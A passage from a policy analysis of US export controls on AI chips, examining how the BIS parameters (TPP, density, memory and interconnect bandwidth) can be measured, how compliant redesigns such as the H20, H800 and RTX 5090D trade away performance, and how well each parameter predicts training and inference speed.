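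BIS anticipated such changes, on paper. If a data centre starts to provide more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies, its owner or operator must obtain a licence. Data centres that already exceeded that amount before the rule must obtain one within 90 days if they want to continue. Data centres, foundries and exporters must also check their customers for direct and indirect Chinese ownership. These requirements depend on continuing knowledge of the user, often in a country where BIS has few inspectors and the operator has a financial reason not to check carefully.

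Nvidia had started to put conditions on its customers before the rule appeared. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners faced a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota. Nvidia can enforce such a quota only if it knows who rents from its customers, and chip data sheets don't contain that information.

Still, the November rule had quick effects. Within a week, Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that rents were falling for one of Nvidia's newest chips as Asian operators looked for American customers. The compute limit may not be the only cause, because the same rule also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

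Restricted chips also get past controls at the point of sale. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that the server imports China records from Taiwan are worth 75 times the server exports Taiwan records to China. Some of the difference arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. Not all of the servers contain AI chips, but the average price of those passing through Indonesia and Malaysia, $350,000 to $450,000, suggests AI hardware. The sellers could have known exactly which chips needed a licence without knowing where those chips would end up.

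Limits on remote access have a different gap. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The chips never leave the country, so there is no export to control.

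## Can the parameter be measured and checked?

A seller who relies on the TPP listed in a chip's data sheet assumes that the definition gives only one answer, that someone besides the manufacturer could check the figure, and that the buyer can't change it later. These assumptions are separate, because an exact definition can still describe something only the manufacturer can observe, and a software update can change a figure that a laboratory has already confirmed.

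### What counts as an operation

The 2022 rule measured compute in operations per second without defining an operation, and comments sent to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) show that readers could interpret the term very differently. The technical notes mentioned "bit-manipulation operations, and/or bitwise operations", which one commenter thought might cover any data processing, including what a network router does. Another asked how to score a programmable chip, whose circuits do no arithmetic until the user configures them. Others wanted a formula. BIS and its technical advisory committee considered writing a manual for the old calculation but decided to replace the calculation.

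A chip's score depends heavily on the counting convention. The A100 scores 2,496 if each multiply-accumulate counts as one operation, 4,992 if it counts as two, and 9,984 if the exporter also uses the doubled speed for matrices with many zeros. Only the first figure is below 4,800. The 2023 notes use the second convention, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) reprinted them unchanged when it corrected other parts of the rule the following April. For programmable chips, the notes require the highest theoretically possible speed, which presumably means the fastest configuration a buyer could load.

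Under the notes, exporters calculate the theoretical maximum and then assume that it equals the highest figure in the manufacturer's literature. The two figures agree for Nvidia's chips because Nvidia advertises their peak speeds. But a company might have a reason to advertise a lower figure, and the notes don't specify which figure would then apply.

### Counting dies, area and links

The TPP formula adds up the processing units "on the integrated circuit", but the notes don't specify whether a package with two dies is one integrated circuit or two. AMD's MI250 has two dies. The whole package has a TPP of 5,792, which puts it in the upper tier. Each die alone would fall in the lower tier, with a TPP of 2,896 and the same performance density, because it has half the compute and half the area.

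In practice, exporters count the whole package as one integrated circuit. The definition of die area supports this, since it refers to "logic dies" in the plural, which makes sense only if one integrated circuit can contain several. But the January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) excludes from interconnect bandwidth any data that a chip sends "to other ICs on the same package", which implies that each die is a separate integrated circuit. On this reading, half of Nvidia's two-die B200 would fall under both January limits, with a TPP of about 18,000 and 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, although the whole B200 exceeds them. BIS surely doesn't intend that, since it wrote the rule for the H200 and its equivalents, but a sentence in the notes would remove the ambiguity.

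Anyone who opens the package can measure the area of its dies, but performance density counts only the area of logic dies with non-planar transistors, so an inspector must also know what each die does and how the foundry made it. One hard case is the bottom layer of an HBM stack, which controls the memory above it and which some manufacturers now make with the same kind of transistors as a processor. In its HBM entry, the Bureau of Industry and Security calls a control interface of this kind a "logic integrated circuit", but it doesn't say whether the interface's area counts towards the density of the processor beside it. If that area counts, adding memory lowers the density slightly.

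With links, a reader can take three different figures from the data sheet of one H100:

- 450 GB/s for NVLink in one direction
- 900 GB/s for NVLink in both directions
- 1,028 GB/s for NVLink and PCIe together, in both directions

The January 2026 rule finally defined the transfer rate. It counts data moving in both directions and includes the connection to the rest of the computer, which gives the H100 a rate of 1,028 GB/s. The rule excludes links inside the package, which also makes a large difference because the two dies of a B200 exchange data at 10,000 GB/s, more than five times the speed of the package's external NVLink connection.

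Total DRAM bandwidth has fewer such problems, since a company can't exclude memory from the total by moving it. Its main limitation is that counting only DRAM leaves out memory built into the processor die.

### What a foundry can see

Suppose a little-known company designs a chip and orders it from a foundry, which prints the dies on wafers. A packaging company then cuts the wafers, joins dies and memory into a package and tests the result. The designer says the chip is below the 3A090 thresholds, and the foundry has to decide whether to believe the claim.

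In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to treat the combination of more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign that a product probably needed a licence, whatever the customer claimed. By January 2025 BIS had decided this was inadequate, because chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the thresholds. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Contracts can prevent a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge even from the file. BIS also said the risk of customers lying was "not hypothetical", because it had seen persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

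The January 2025 rule therefore starts from facts that a manufacturer can verify. The foundry always knows which process it used, and it can work out the number of transistors with the packaging company. If it used a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything more advanced, or non-planar transistors, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in the upper tier of 3A090 and that its designer intended it for data centres. The foundry or packaging company then needs a licence to ship it anywhere in the world, unless one of three things rebuts the presumption:

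- The designer is on a list of companies approved by BIS, or is "authorized", which at first meant based in Taiwan or certain partner countries, without a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and willing to have the foundry report on its orders.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed places, and attests that it is under a transistor limit.
- An approved packaging company does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

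| Final package | Must have fewer than | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| With or without HBM | 30 billion transistors | All exports |
| Without HBM | 35 billion transistors | Exports completed in 2027 |
| Without HBM | 40 billion transistors | Exports completed in 2029 or later |

(As printed, the schedule has no separate figure for 2028.)

The manufacturer can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. BIS warns that the result may be far above the true number. For example, the A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, and its process fits about 90 million transistors into each. This gives an estimate of about 74 billion transistors, but the chip has 54 billion. An estimate below the limit is therefore safe to rely on. In borderline cases, the manufacturer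 can use design software to count the transistors more exactly.

Transistor count is a poor substitute for TPP, though. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, more than the H100's 80 billion. It is exempt from the presumption only because Apple is one of the 33 designers on the original approved list. The limit can also miss chips powerful enough to be controlled. BIS considers a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip, but at the H100's ratio of compute to transistors, a chip with 30 billion would have a TPP of about 5,900. A chip with the H100's performance density reaches the upper tier at a TPP of 1,600, which would take only about 8 billion transistors at the same ratio.

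Such a chip would still legally need a licence. Passing the transistor test only lets the foundry rely on the designer's performance figures again. The rule makes it harder to lie about large chips but does much less to prevent lies about small, dense ones, which a buyer could use in larger numbers.

Companies in partner countries were due to lose their authorized status after 13 April 2026 unless they had applied for full approval, in which case they could keep it for up to 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) postponed that date a few days beforehand. In November 2026 it tightened the rule for designers that are neither approved nor authorized, which had to rely on transistor counts. Morrison Foerster explains that foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to rebut the presumption for these designers, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent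 is based. BIS has moved further from measuring the chip and closer to vetting the customer, which suggests that it didn't fully trust the measurement.

### What an independent laboratory can establish

The January 2026 rule adds a check on finished chips for exports to China that qualify for case-by-case review. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an outside laboratory must confirm the TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity stated in the licence application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale apart from its fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter must then find another before its applications can again receive case-by-case review.

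Chips made in Taiwan must also enter the United States for testing before going to China. Mayer Brown notes that companies importing covered chips for resale abroad will face the 25 per cent tariff announced the same week.

The laboratory can test a representative sample from the batch instead of every chip, and the rule doesn't set a sample size. If 1 per cent of the chips in a large batch were faster than declared, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them 63 per cent of the time, and a sample of 300 would do so 95 per cent of the time. If half the batch were faster, a sample of five would include at least one faster chip 97 per cent of the time. Sampling should therefore catch a company that misdescribes a whole product, but it could easily miss a few substituted chips.

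The laboratory must also confirm that a chip's capabilities are "at or below" the declared figures, which is harder because running software on a chip shows only how fast it ran that time. If an H200 sustains 700 trillion 16-bit operations per second in a test, that corresponds to a score of 11,200, well under the declared 15,832. But real programs rarely reach a chip's peak, and a faster chip slowed by its firmware could give the same result.

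To establish the maximum, the laboratory has to find out how many arithmetic units work, how many operations each performs per cycle and how fast the clock can run. For most of this, it would need the manufacturer's documentation or lengthy examination of the chip under a microscope. Memory bandwidth is easier to establish because the laboratory can count the HBM stacks, and industry standards specify how many data wires each stack has and how fast those wires normally run.

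A customs officer can do much less, because the officer sees only a box, a model number and the classification that the exporter has declared. Useful checks therefore have to happen before the chip reaches the border. In 2023, BIS changed its export filing requirements to make shipments of controlled chips easier to identify in government records, but this helps only if exporters declare their chips honestly.

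### Limits in silicon and limits in settings

Every control parameter here except die area depends on both what the manufacturer builds into the chip and what it sets afterwards. The number of arithmetic units is physical, but the manufacturer can disable some of them with fuses, and firmware usually controls the clock speed. Memory bandwidth depends on the number of stacks in the package and how fast the chip runs them. Links have a fixed number of connections, but the manufacturer can disable some or slow them down.

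The table compares the ratings of several chips for China with those of the full versions. For memory, it compares the ratings with the top speed in the HBM3 standard.

| Chip and parameter | Rated | Full version or standard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 (H100) | 6.7 |
| H800, links | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s (H100) | 2.3 |
| A800, links | 400 GB/s | 600 GB/s (A100) | 1.5 |
| H20, memory | 4,000 GB/s | 4,915 GB/s (six stacks at 819) | 1.2 |

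The ratio shows how much an inspector has to take on trust. An inspector who counted the H20's memory stacks would get within about a fifth of its rated bandwidth, but one who measured its die, which is the same size as the H100's, could overestimate its TPP by a factor of almost seven. A high ratio doesn't mean that the buyer can recover the missing performance. Nvidia made the A800 by blowing fuses on A100s, according to CSET's industry sources, and that change is permanent.

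Restrictions in software are weaker, as Tiny Corp.'s modified drivers for the RTX 4090 showed. The 2022 rule covered links that a buyer could speed up later, but the January 2026 definition of interconnect bandwidth doesn't mention them. The January rule requires applicants to explain any changes to a model's specifications since launch, which should draw attention to cut-down versions. However, the laboratory tests the chip before export, and nobody has to test it again in China.

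Packaging can also change after a manufacturer has declared its figures. In the reported trade in loosely attached HBM stacks, the buyer wanted to take the package apart. BIS's HBM control exempts a package that also contains a processor if its "dominant function" is processing. Measurement can't settle whether a cheap processor with several expensive memory stacks meets that description, because the answer depends on a judgement about the package's purpose.

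### A test that measures nothing

The best-known judgement of this kind in 3A090 is whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres. Below a TPP of 4,800, the entry applies only to such chips. Nvidia's L40 is in the lower tier because it is a data-centre chip. A chip with the same TPP and density that Nvidia sold only for gaming would fall outside the entry.

Officials apply the test by looking at documents. Since April 2024, a company notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security of a sale has had to supply the chip's TPP and performance density, along with a data sheet or other evidence of the chip's "intended design goal" and marketing. The manufacturer writes most of this evidence and can change a brochure much more cheaply than a die, although physical features such as sockets for fast links are harder to explain away.

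The test also depends on what the designer intended the chip for, but the buyer decides where to install it, and a card marketed for gaming also works in a server. A foundry can't assess a customer's marketing plans for a chip that doesn't exist yet, so the foundry presumption covers purpose as well as performance.

The four numerical parameters are all easier to check than this. Memory bandwidth is the easiest, because its definition has the fewest gaps and an outsider can estimate it by counting memory stacks. TPP is second. Its formula is clear once everyone agrees to count whole packages, but confirming a chip's peak usually requires the manufacturer's help. Performance density is third, because it requires a correct TPP and a decision about which dies count, although its value is the same for one die of a matched pair as for both. Interconnect bandwidth is the hardest of the four. It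 had no proper definition until 2026, and the buyer can replace the driver that limits a card's direct transfers.

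## How much capability does a compliant redesign give up?

A parameter that everyone can measure is still a weak control if a designer can bring a chip under the threshold without losing much performance. The control's strength depends on how much useful performance the redesigned chip loses and how much a buyer must spend to recover it.

The loss depends partly on where BIS set the threshold. Nvidia removed a third of the A100's link speed to make the A800, but 85 per cent of the H100's compute to make the H20. A fairer comparison divides the loss by the size of the cut:

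loss ratio = percentage of speed lost ÷ percentage cut from the parameter

If the ratio is 1, a chip with 30 per cent less of the controlled parameter does its work 30 per cent more slowly, and if the ratio is 0, the cut doesn't slow the chip at all.

### What Nvidia removed from the A100 and H100

The speed of the NVLink connection is "the only difference" between the A100 and the A800, according to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a guide for people who sell and install servers. NVIDIA's A100 data sheet lists the same compute and memory figures as the guide gives for the A800. The H800 similarly replaced the H100 in China.

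| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | NVLink, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 2,039 | 600 |
| A800 (80 GB) | 312 | 2,039 | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 3,350 | 400 |

Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*), but this hardly matters for AI.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

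The best-documented use of these chips is the training of DeepSeek-V3, which Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, describe from the hardware side. The model has 671 billion weights. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 2,048 H800s trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2.66 million chip-hours. (Later stages of training took another 0.12 million.)

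Like Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In a typical layer, each token passes through one shared expert (a block of weights) and eight of 256 others. Since the experts are on different chips, the chips must send each other tokens and return the results.

The heaviest NVLink traffic comes from splitting every layer across several chips, as in the earlier all-reduce example. Zhao and colleagues explain that DeepSeek avoided this during training because it is inefficient on the H800's slower links. DeepSeek instead divided the model's layers among 16 stages, each passing its results to the next, and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. The drawback of such stages is that chips have to wait at the start and end of each batch, which took up about 2.1 seconds of every 19.9-second training step.

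DeepSeek also designed the model so that a token's eight experts were never in more than four servers, when they could have been in eight. A chip sent the token over the network once to each of those servers, and NVLink carried it to the right chips inside. This halved the worst-case network traffic. Sending tokens to the experts as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers halved the outgoing traffic again.

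Even so, exchanging data took about as long as calculating, so the chips would have spent about half their time on exchanges if they had done the two in turn. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that feeds batches into the stages from both ends, so that a chip can calculate on one batch while another batch's data is in transit. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, almost all of the exchanges then took place during calculation. But managing the traffic occupied up to 20 of each chip's 132 streaming multiprocessors (about 15 per cent), the blocks that contain its arithmetic units.

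Zhao and colleagues measured 432 trillion operations per second on each chip, or 43.7 per cent of its 16-bit peak. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a peak of about 989 trillion, which confirms that Nvidia had not reduced the H100's AI computing speed. The percentage overstates the run's efficiency because DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high.

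### How much did the slow links cost DeepSeek?

DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s, so nobody knows how much faster training would have been on them. The company's figures suggest the difference would have been modest.

In practice, NVLink on the H800 carried about 160 GB/s each way, and the network between servers carried about 50 GB/s. In the time a server took to receive one token over the network, NVLink could pass it on to 3.2 experts. DeepSeek sent each token to eight experts in four servers, an average of only two per server. It calculated that it could have used 13 experts per token without increasing communication time. So the network was the bottleneck, and NVLink had capacity to spare even after Nvidia cut its bandwidth.

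Nvidia had not slowed the network between servers. Each server has eight 400-gigabit network cards, as does a typical H100 server, though Zhao and colleagues present the cards as compensation for slow NVLink. The four-server limit and much of the overlapping would have been useful on H100s too.

Faster NVLink might still have helped in ways the figures don't measure. DeepSeek could have split individual layers across chips, used fewer pipeline stages and left its chips idle for less time. It might also have designed a better model if it hadn't had to fit the design to the hardware. The engineering took a lot of skilled labour, since the team wrote some of the communication code in Nvidia's low-level instruction language.

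Suppose the slow links reduced DeepSeek's training speed by 15 per cent, which is a generous estimate. H100s would then have saved about 400,000 of the 2.66 million chip-hours. At the rent of $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumes, the 56 per cent cut in link speed would have cost the company about $800,000 in computing time, plus the engineers' salaries.

The number of chips seems to have been a more serious problem. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" the company installed just over 2,000.

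Answering users puts more strain on the links between chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek runs V3 on groups of 32 H800s for prefill and 144 for decode. In decode, each chip handles few tokens at a time, so there is little computation to overlap with the exchange of data between chips. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the 50 GB/s network limits each user to about 67 tokens per second. If all the chips were connected at 900 GB/s each way, as in Nvidia's newest 72-chip systems, the limit would be about 1,200. Speed rises in proportion to bandwidth in this estimate, which is theoretical and ignores most of the computing time.

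An H100 on the same network would also be limited to 67 tokens per second. The capability lost therefore depends on which link the designer slows, and the 2022 rule let Nvidia slow the one that mattered less.

### Recovering lost compute

Nvidia's gaming cards provide a clean example of a cut in compute. The RTX 5090D, made for China, has the same graphics performance as the RTX 5090, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* lists its AI speed as 2,375 trillion operations per second instead of 3,352. In a data sheet for a related card, NVIDIA (2026) explains that such figures are for 4-bit numbers and include the doubled speed for matrices with many zeros. BIS doesn't count the doubling, so the card's score is:

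TPP = 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750

The limit for a gaming card is 4,800. The full RTX 5090 scores 6,704 by the same method, so Nvidia removed 29 per cent of its AI compute, with almost no effect that a player would notice. For work that keeps the arithmetic units busy, such as prefill, the card can lose up to 29 per cent of its speed, a loss ratio of 1.

A buyer can recover lost compute only by adding chips. Matching the compute of 2,048 H100s takes about 13,700 H20s. *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (CP24, 2025) gives a price of $10,000 to $12,000 per H20, so these would cost $137 million to $164 million. The H100s would cost $82 million even at $40,000 each. The H20s would draw about 5.5 megawatts at their rated power, compared with 1.4 megawatts for the H100s.

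Networking adds to the cost. Zhao and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's network design costs about $4,400 per chip in clusters of up to 16,384 chips. The network would therefore cost $60 million for the H20s and $9 million for the H100s. A larger cluster may need a third layer of switches, which raises the cost to about $7,500 per chip. A system with more chips is also more likely to have a failure during a run, and each failure can force a restart.

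The premium for the same computing power is much smaller if a compliant chip's price falls along with its performance. In 2025 Nvidia was planning the B30A for China, which would reportedly have half of everything in its flagship B300, with one die instead of two and four HBM stacks instead of eight, at about half the price. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 per cent more than an equally powerful one of B300s.

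The B30A's compute was far above the thresholds, so it was not a compliant redesign, but it shows why halving a chip does little to stop a buyer who can afford twice as many. Cutting compute by 85 per cent is a bigger obstacle, partly because the buyer must pay for memory, packaging and a network connection on every small chip. In the H20's case, the extra memory is at least useful for decode.

### Huawei's 384-chip system

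Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is a large-scale test of linking many weaker chips. It joins 384 Ascend 910C processors in one system. US and allied manufacturing controls limit the 910C, which isn't a redesign made to comply with chip export rules, but a buyer of cut-down Nvidia chips would face the same engineering problem in linking them.

IFP treats 275,000 of Huawei's 910Cs as equal in compute to 55,000 of Nvidia's B300s, a ratio of five to one. By that measure, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which contains 384 910Cs, equals about 77 B300s. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 has 72, so Huawei has slightly exceeded its total compute with a much weaker chip.

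Huawei's system needs more electricity and more spending on hardware than Nvidia's to deliver the same performance. IFP estimates that Nvidia's best Blackwell servers have 2.5 times the processing performance per watt of Huawei's system, and that a B30A would provide 2.9 times as much performance per dollar as a 910C. It also says Huawei's software is prone to faults that are hard to fix, especially in large clusters.

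Power may be the easiest of these requirements for China to meet, since IFP notes that the country has several times the electricity generation capacity of the United States. Chips and memory are scarcer. Five 910Cs contain 40 HBM stacks, compared with eight in the B300 they replace. Reportedly, only 5 to 20 per cent of the dies made for Huawei's AI chips work, while IFP thinks the share for Nvidia is probably 60 to 80 per cent. A country that cannot get enough chips will find it hard to scale up a strategy that uses five chips in place of one, however well the links between them work.

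### Paying for lower density with silicon

A designer can lower a chip's performance density by increasing its area, without making it slower. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,300 would need about 118 square millimetres of silicon at the H100's density. To stay below the density limit of 3.2, it would need at least 719 square millimetres, about six times as much.

Larger dies also suffer more from defects. The wafer figures from Goujon and Kleinhans allow a rough estimate of the cost, again with 20 random defects that each ruin a different die:

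| Die for a TPP of 2,300 | Dies per wafer | Good dies | Silicon cost per good die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 mm², controlled | about 500 | 480 | $35 |
| 719 mm², exempt | about 76 | 56 | $304 |

(The costs assume a wafer price of $17,000.)

The exempt design uses almost nine times as much of a wafer for each good chip. The extra wafer area costs only about $270 per chip, or 2 to 3 per cent of what an H20 sells for, which the buyer would barely notice. Foundry capacity is a more serious constraint, because every wafer spent on oversized dies for China is unavailable for other products.

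The company could reduce even this cost by selling many dies that would otherwise be scrap. If it needs only a sixth of the arithmetic units on a large die, most defects will fall in parts it was going to disable anyway. An H100 die with a damaged corner, for instance, could still have enough working units for a chip with 15 per cent of the H100's compute.

It could also divide the area among smaller dies, which generally have better yields, as Del Sozzo and colleagues observe. For the exempt chip with a TPP just under 4,800, using dies the size of a phone processor (about 98 square millimetres) instead of A100-size ones would raise the number of chips per wafer from 11 to 18, although each package would have to hold 31 dies. Nvidia's multi-die boards of the 2010s connected their dies through a fairly slow switch, but its newer products use fast direct connections, so splitting a chip reduces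 performance less than it used to.

The most attractive option is to fill the extra area with something useful, such as cache, the fast memory on the processor die. CSET reports that a Commerce Department official confirmed in November 2023 that the area includes caches. A large cache lowers the density without adding to TPP, and the chip needs to use the slower memory outside the die less often. A designer could therefore meet the density limit and get a better chip for some tasks.

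Mounting several exempt chips on one circuit board doesn't avoid the thresholds, according to CSET, because BIS adds up everything on the board.

### Cards cut to 1,400 GB/s

After the April 2025 letters, Nvidia produced two cards for China with memory bandwidth just under the reported limit of 1,400 GB/s. The RTX 5090D V2 is the better test of what a redesign gives up because it has the same compute as the original 5090D. Nvidia disabled four of its 16 memory channels, which reduced bandwidth from 1,792 to 1,344 GB/s and capacity from 32 to 24 GB. Each channel carries 112 GB/s, so a thirteenth active channel would have put the card over the limit, at 1,456 GB/s. According to Tom's Hardware, the launch price stayed at $2,299.

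The Chinese site Expreview compared the two cards. Wccftech's *China Exclusive RTX 5090 D V2 Benchmarks Reveal 2% Slower Performance* reports the results:

| Type of test | Speed lost by the V2 | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | about 2% | 0.1 |
| AI | about 10% | 0.4 |
| Productivity software | up to 25% | up to 1 |

Gaming performance hardly fell, which supports the view that a memory limit can spare ordinary users. AI performance fell by less than the 25 per cent expected for single-user decode, probably because the tests included some tasks that depend on compute. The tests also can't fully separate the effects of bandwidth and memory capacity. A model that fits in 32 GB but not in 24 GB may slow down drastically on the V2 because of its smaller capacity, whatever its bandwidth.

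The second card, the RTX Pro 6000D (also called the RTX6000D), is a larger model intended mainly for inference. Its bandwidth is 1,398 GB/s. Nvidia sells two full versions elsewhere, with different memory speeds:

| Card | Memory interface, bits | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX Pro 6000, workstation | 512 | 1,792 | 24,064 |
| RTX Pro 6000, server | 512 | 1,597 | 24,064 |
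| RTX Pro 6000D | 448 | 1,398 | 19,968 |

The first two rows come from specifications by NVIDIA and NVIDIA (2025), and the 6000D's interface and core figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000D squeaks ahead of RTX 5090D in Geekbench OpenCL*. The 6000D is more likely based on the server version, because seven-eighths of that version's bandwidth is almost exactly the 6000D's 1,398 GB/s. So Nvidia seems to have disabled only an eighth of the memory interface.

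In the 6000D, Nvidia also removed 17 per cent of the cores and probably cut AI compute by much more. The server version has a TPP of about 8,000. To sell the 6000D without a licence, Nvidia had to bring this below 4,800, or below 2,400 if the card counts as a data-centre chip, which would mean a loss of at least 70 per cent.

The card changed in too many ways at once to isolate the effect of the memory limit, but its reception gives some idea of the combined effect. OODA Loop's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms* cites sources who said that samples were slower than the RTX 5090, which buyers could get on the grey market for less than half the 6000D's price of about 50,000 yuan ($7,000). The Chinese government soon barred the country's largest technology companies from buying Nvidia chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Why nobody is buying Nvidia 6000D in China*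 suggests that this may have been the real reason for the weak demand.

The H20 is a more useful comparison for judging the limit. Matching one H20's memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s takes about 2.9 of the new cards, which would cost $20,000, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for the H20. The new cards also lack NVLink, so when a model is too large for one card, the cards running it have to exchange data over the slower PCIe connection.

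### Why better software leaves a memory gap

DeepSeek found ways to save memory bandwidth as well as link bandwidth. V3 compresses its stored record of a conversation to 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It can also predict the token after next and check that prediction in the same pass through the model. These predictions are right 80 to 90 per cent of the time, so V3 generates text about 1.8 times as fast.

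Compression, like Tencent's methods, also speeds up unrestricted chips. If it halves the data that decode must read, a card with 25 per cent less bandwidth takes half as long as before but is still 25 per cent slower than the full version. The gap closes only if the software cuts memory traffic so much that compute becomes the limit on both cards.

Link speed is different because faster links stop helping once chips can finish exchanging data while they compute. DeepSeek's work on communication therefore did more to offset its disadvantage in training than its work on memory could do for someone running a model on a 5090D V2.

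### Which cut costs the most?

A given percentage cut reduces the buyer's capability most when applied to compute, followed by memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and performance density. The table shows the loss for the kind of work each parameter mainly affects.

| Parameter | Redesign | Cut | Speed lost | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | RTX 5090 to 5090D | 29% | up to 29% in prefill | up to 1 |
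| Memory bandwidth | RTX 5090D to 5090D V2 | 25% | 10% in AI tests, up to 25% in decode | 0.4 to 1 |
| Interconnect bandwidth | H100 to H800 | 56% | 0 to 27% in training | 0 to 0.5 |
| Performance density | Same TPP on more silicon | Any | None | 0 |

Only the 10 per cent for AI tests is a measurement. The other figures are calculations, and the range for interconnect comes from the all-reduce example with and without perfect overlap. (Training that takes 37 per cent longer runs 27 per cent more slowly.)

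Compute ranks first because it limits training, prefill and decode for large groups of users, while memory bandwidth, in second place, mostly limits decode for smaller groups. The two are close, and their order reverses for a buyer who mainly wants fast answers for a few users. Interconnect bandwidth would rank higher if the rule had covered the network between servers, where DeepSeek's bottleneck was. Density ranks last because a designer can meet a density limit by using more silicon, which costs a few hundred dollars a chip.

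## How well does each parameter predict training and inference performance?

If a parameter predicts performance well, a chip with twice the value should work about twice as fast. Most pairs of chips test this poorly because the newer chip usually has more of everything. Nvidia's H100 and H20 are a good test because the H20 has far less compute but faster memory, on a die of the same size, so which chip ranks higher depends on the parameter.

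### One model on an H100 and an H20

*Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) describes a method for tuning servers that run language models and lists the compute and memory of both chips. The table adds the parameters from the export rules.

| | H100 | H20 | H20 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| Performance density | 19.45 | 2.91 | 0.15 |
| Trillion 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 | 296 | 0.15 |
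| Memory bandwidth, GB/s | 3,350 | 4,000 | 1.19 |
| NVLink, GB/s | 900 | 900 | 1.00 |
| Memory capacity, GB | 80 | 96 | 1.20 |

Take a model with 70 billion weights, stored in one byte each, and suppose that a single chip has room for the model and all its users' conversations. In decode, the chip must read all 70 GB for every new token:

- H100: 70 ÷ 3,350 = 20.9 milliseconds
- H20: 70 ÷ 4,000 = 17.5 milliseconds

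One user therefore gets about 48 tokens per second from the H100 and 57 from the H20.

Each token also requires 140 billion operations, two per weight, which take 0.07 milliseconds on the H100 and 0.47 on the H20. When a chip serves several users together, it reads the weights once for all of them but does separate arithmetic for each. The arithmetic takes as long as the reading at about 295 users on the H100 (20.9 ÷ 0.07) and at only 37 on the H20 (17.5 ÷ 0.47), and with more users than that, compute limits the chip's speed.

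| Users served together | H100, ms per step | H20, ms per step | H100, tokens per second | H20, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 17.5 | 48 | 57 |
| 37 | 20.9 | 17.5 | 1,770 | 2,110 |
| 44 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 2,110 | 2,110 |
| 100 | 20.9 | 47.3 | 4,790 | 2,110 |
| 295 | 20.9 | 139.5 | 14,100 | 2,110 |

The H20 leads up to 44 users. At 295, the H100 writes nearly seven times as many tokens.

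The H100 is much faster than the H20 at prefill. Processing a single 4,000-token prompt takes 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, which the H100 completes in 0.28 seconds and the H20 in 1.89 seconds. Training, like prefill, depends mainly on compute, so a developer needs nearly seven H20s to replace each H100.

A request includes both prefill and decode. After a 4,000-token prompt, the H20 starts its answer 1.6 seconds later than the H100 and then gains about 3.4 milliseconds per token, so it finishes first if the answer is longer than about 470 tokens. With 37 users, each chip has 37 prompts to process, but the H20 still gains only a few milliseconds per step. It then needs answers of about 7,500 tokens each to catch up, even counting the time it saves by reading the stored conversations faster. A provider with busy servers and answers of ordinary length would get more work out of an H100.

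No single parameter ranks these two chips correctly on every task. Total processing performance (TPP) ranks them correctly for training, prefill and decode with hundreds of users, and almost exactly predicts the ratio of their speeds on those tasks. It ranks them incorrectly for decode with a few users, which is the only task where memory bandwidth ranks them correctly. Performance density adds nothing to TPP here because the dies are the same size. NVLink speed is the same on both chips, so it doesn't predict that one trains nearly seven times as fast as the other.

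### Memory capacity and the design of the model

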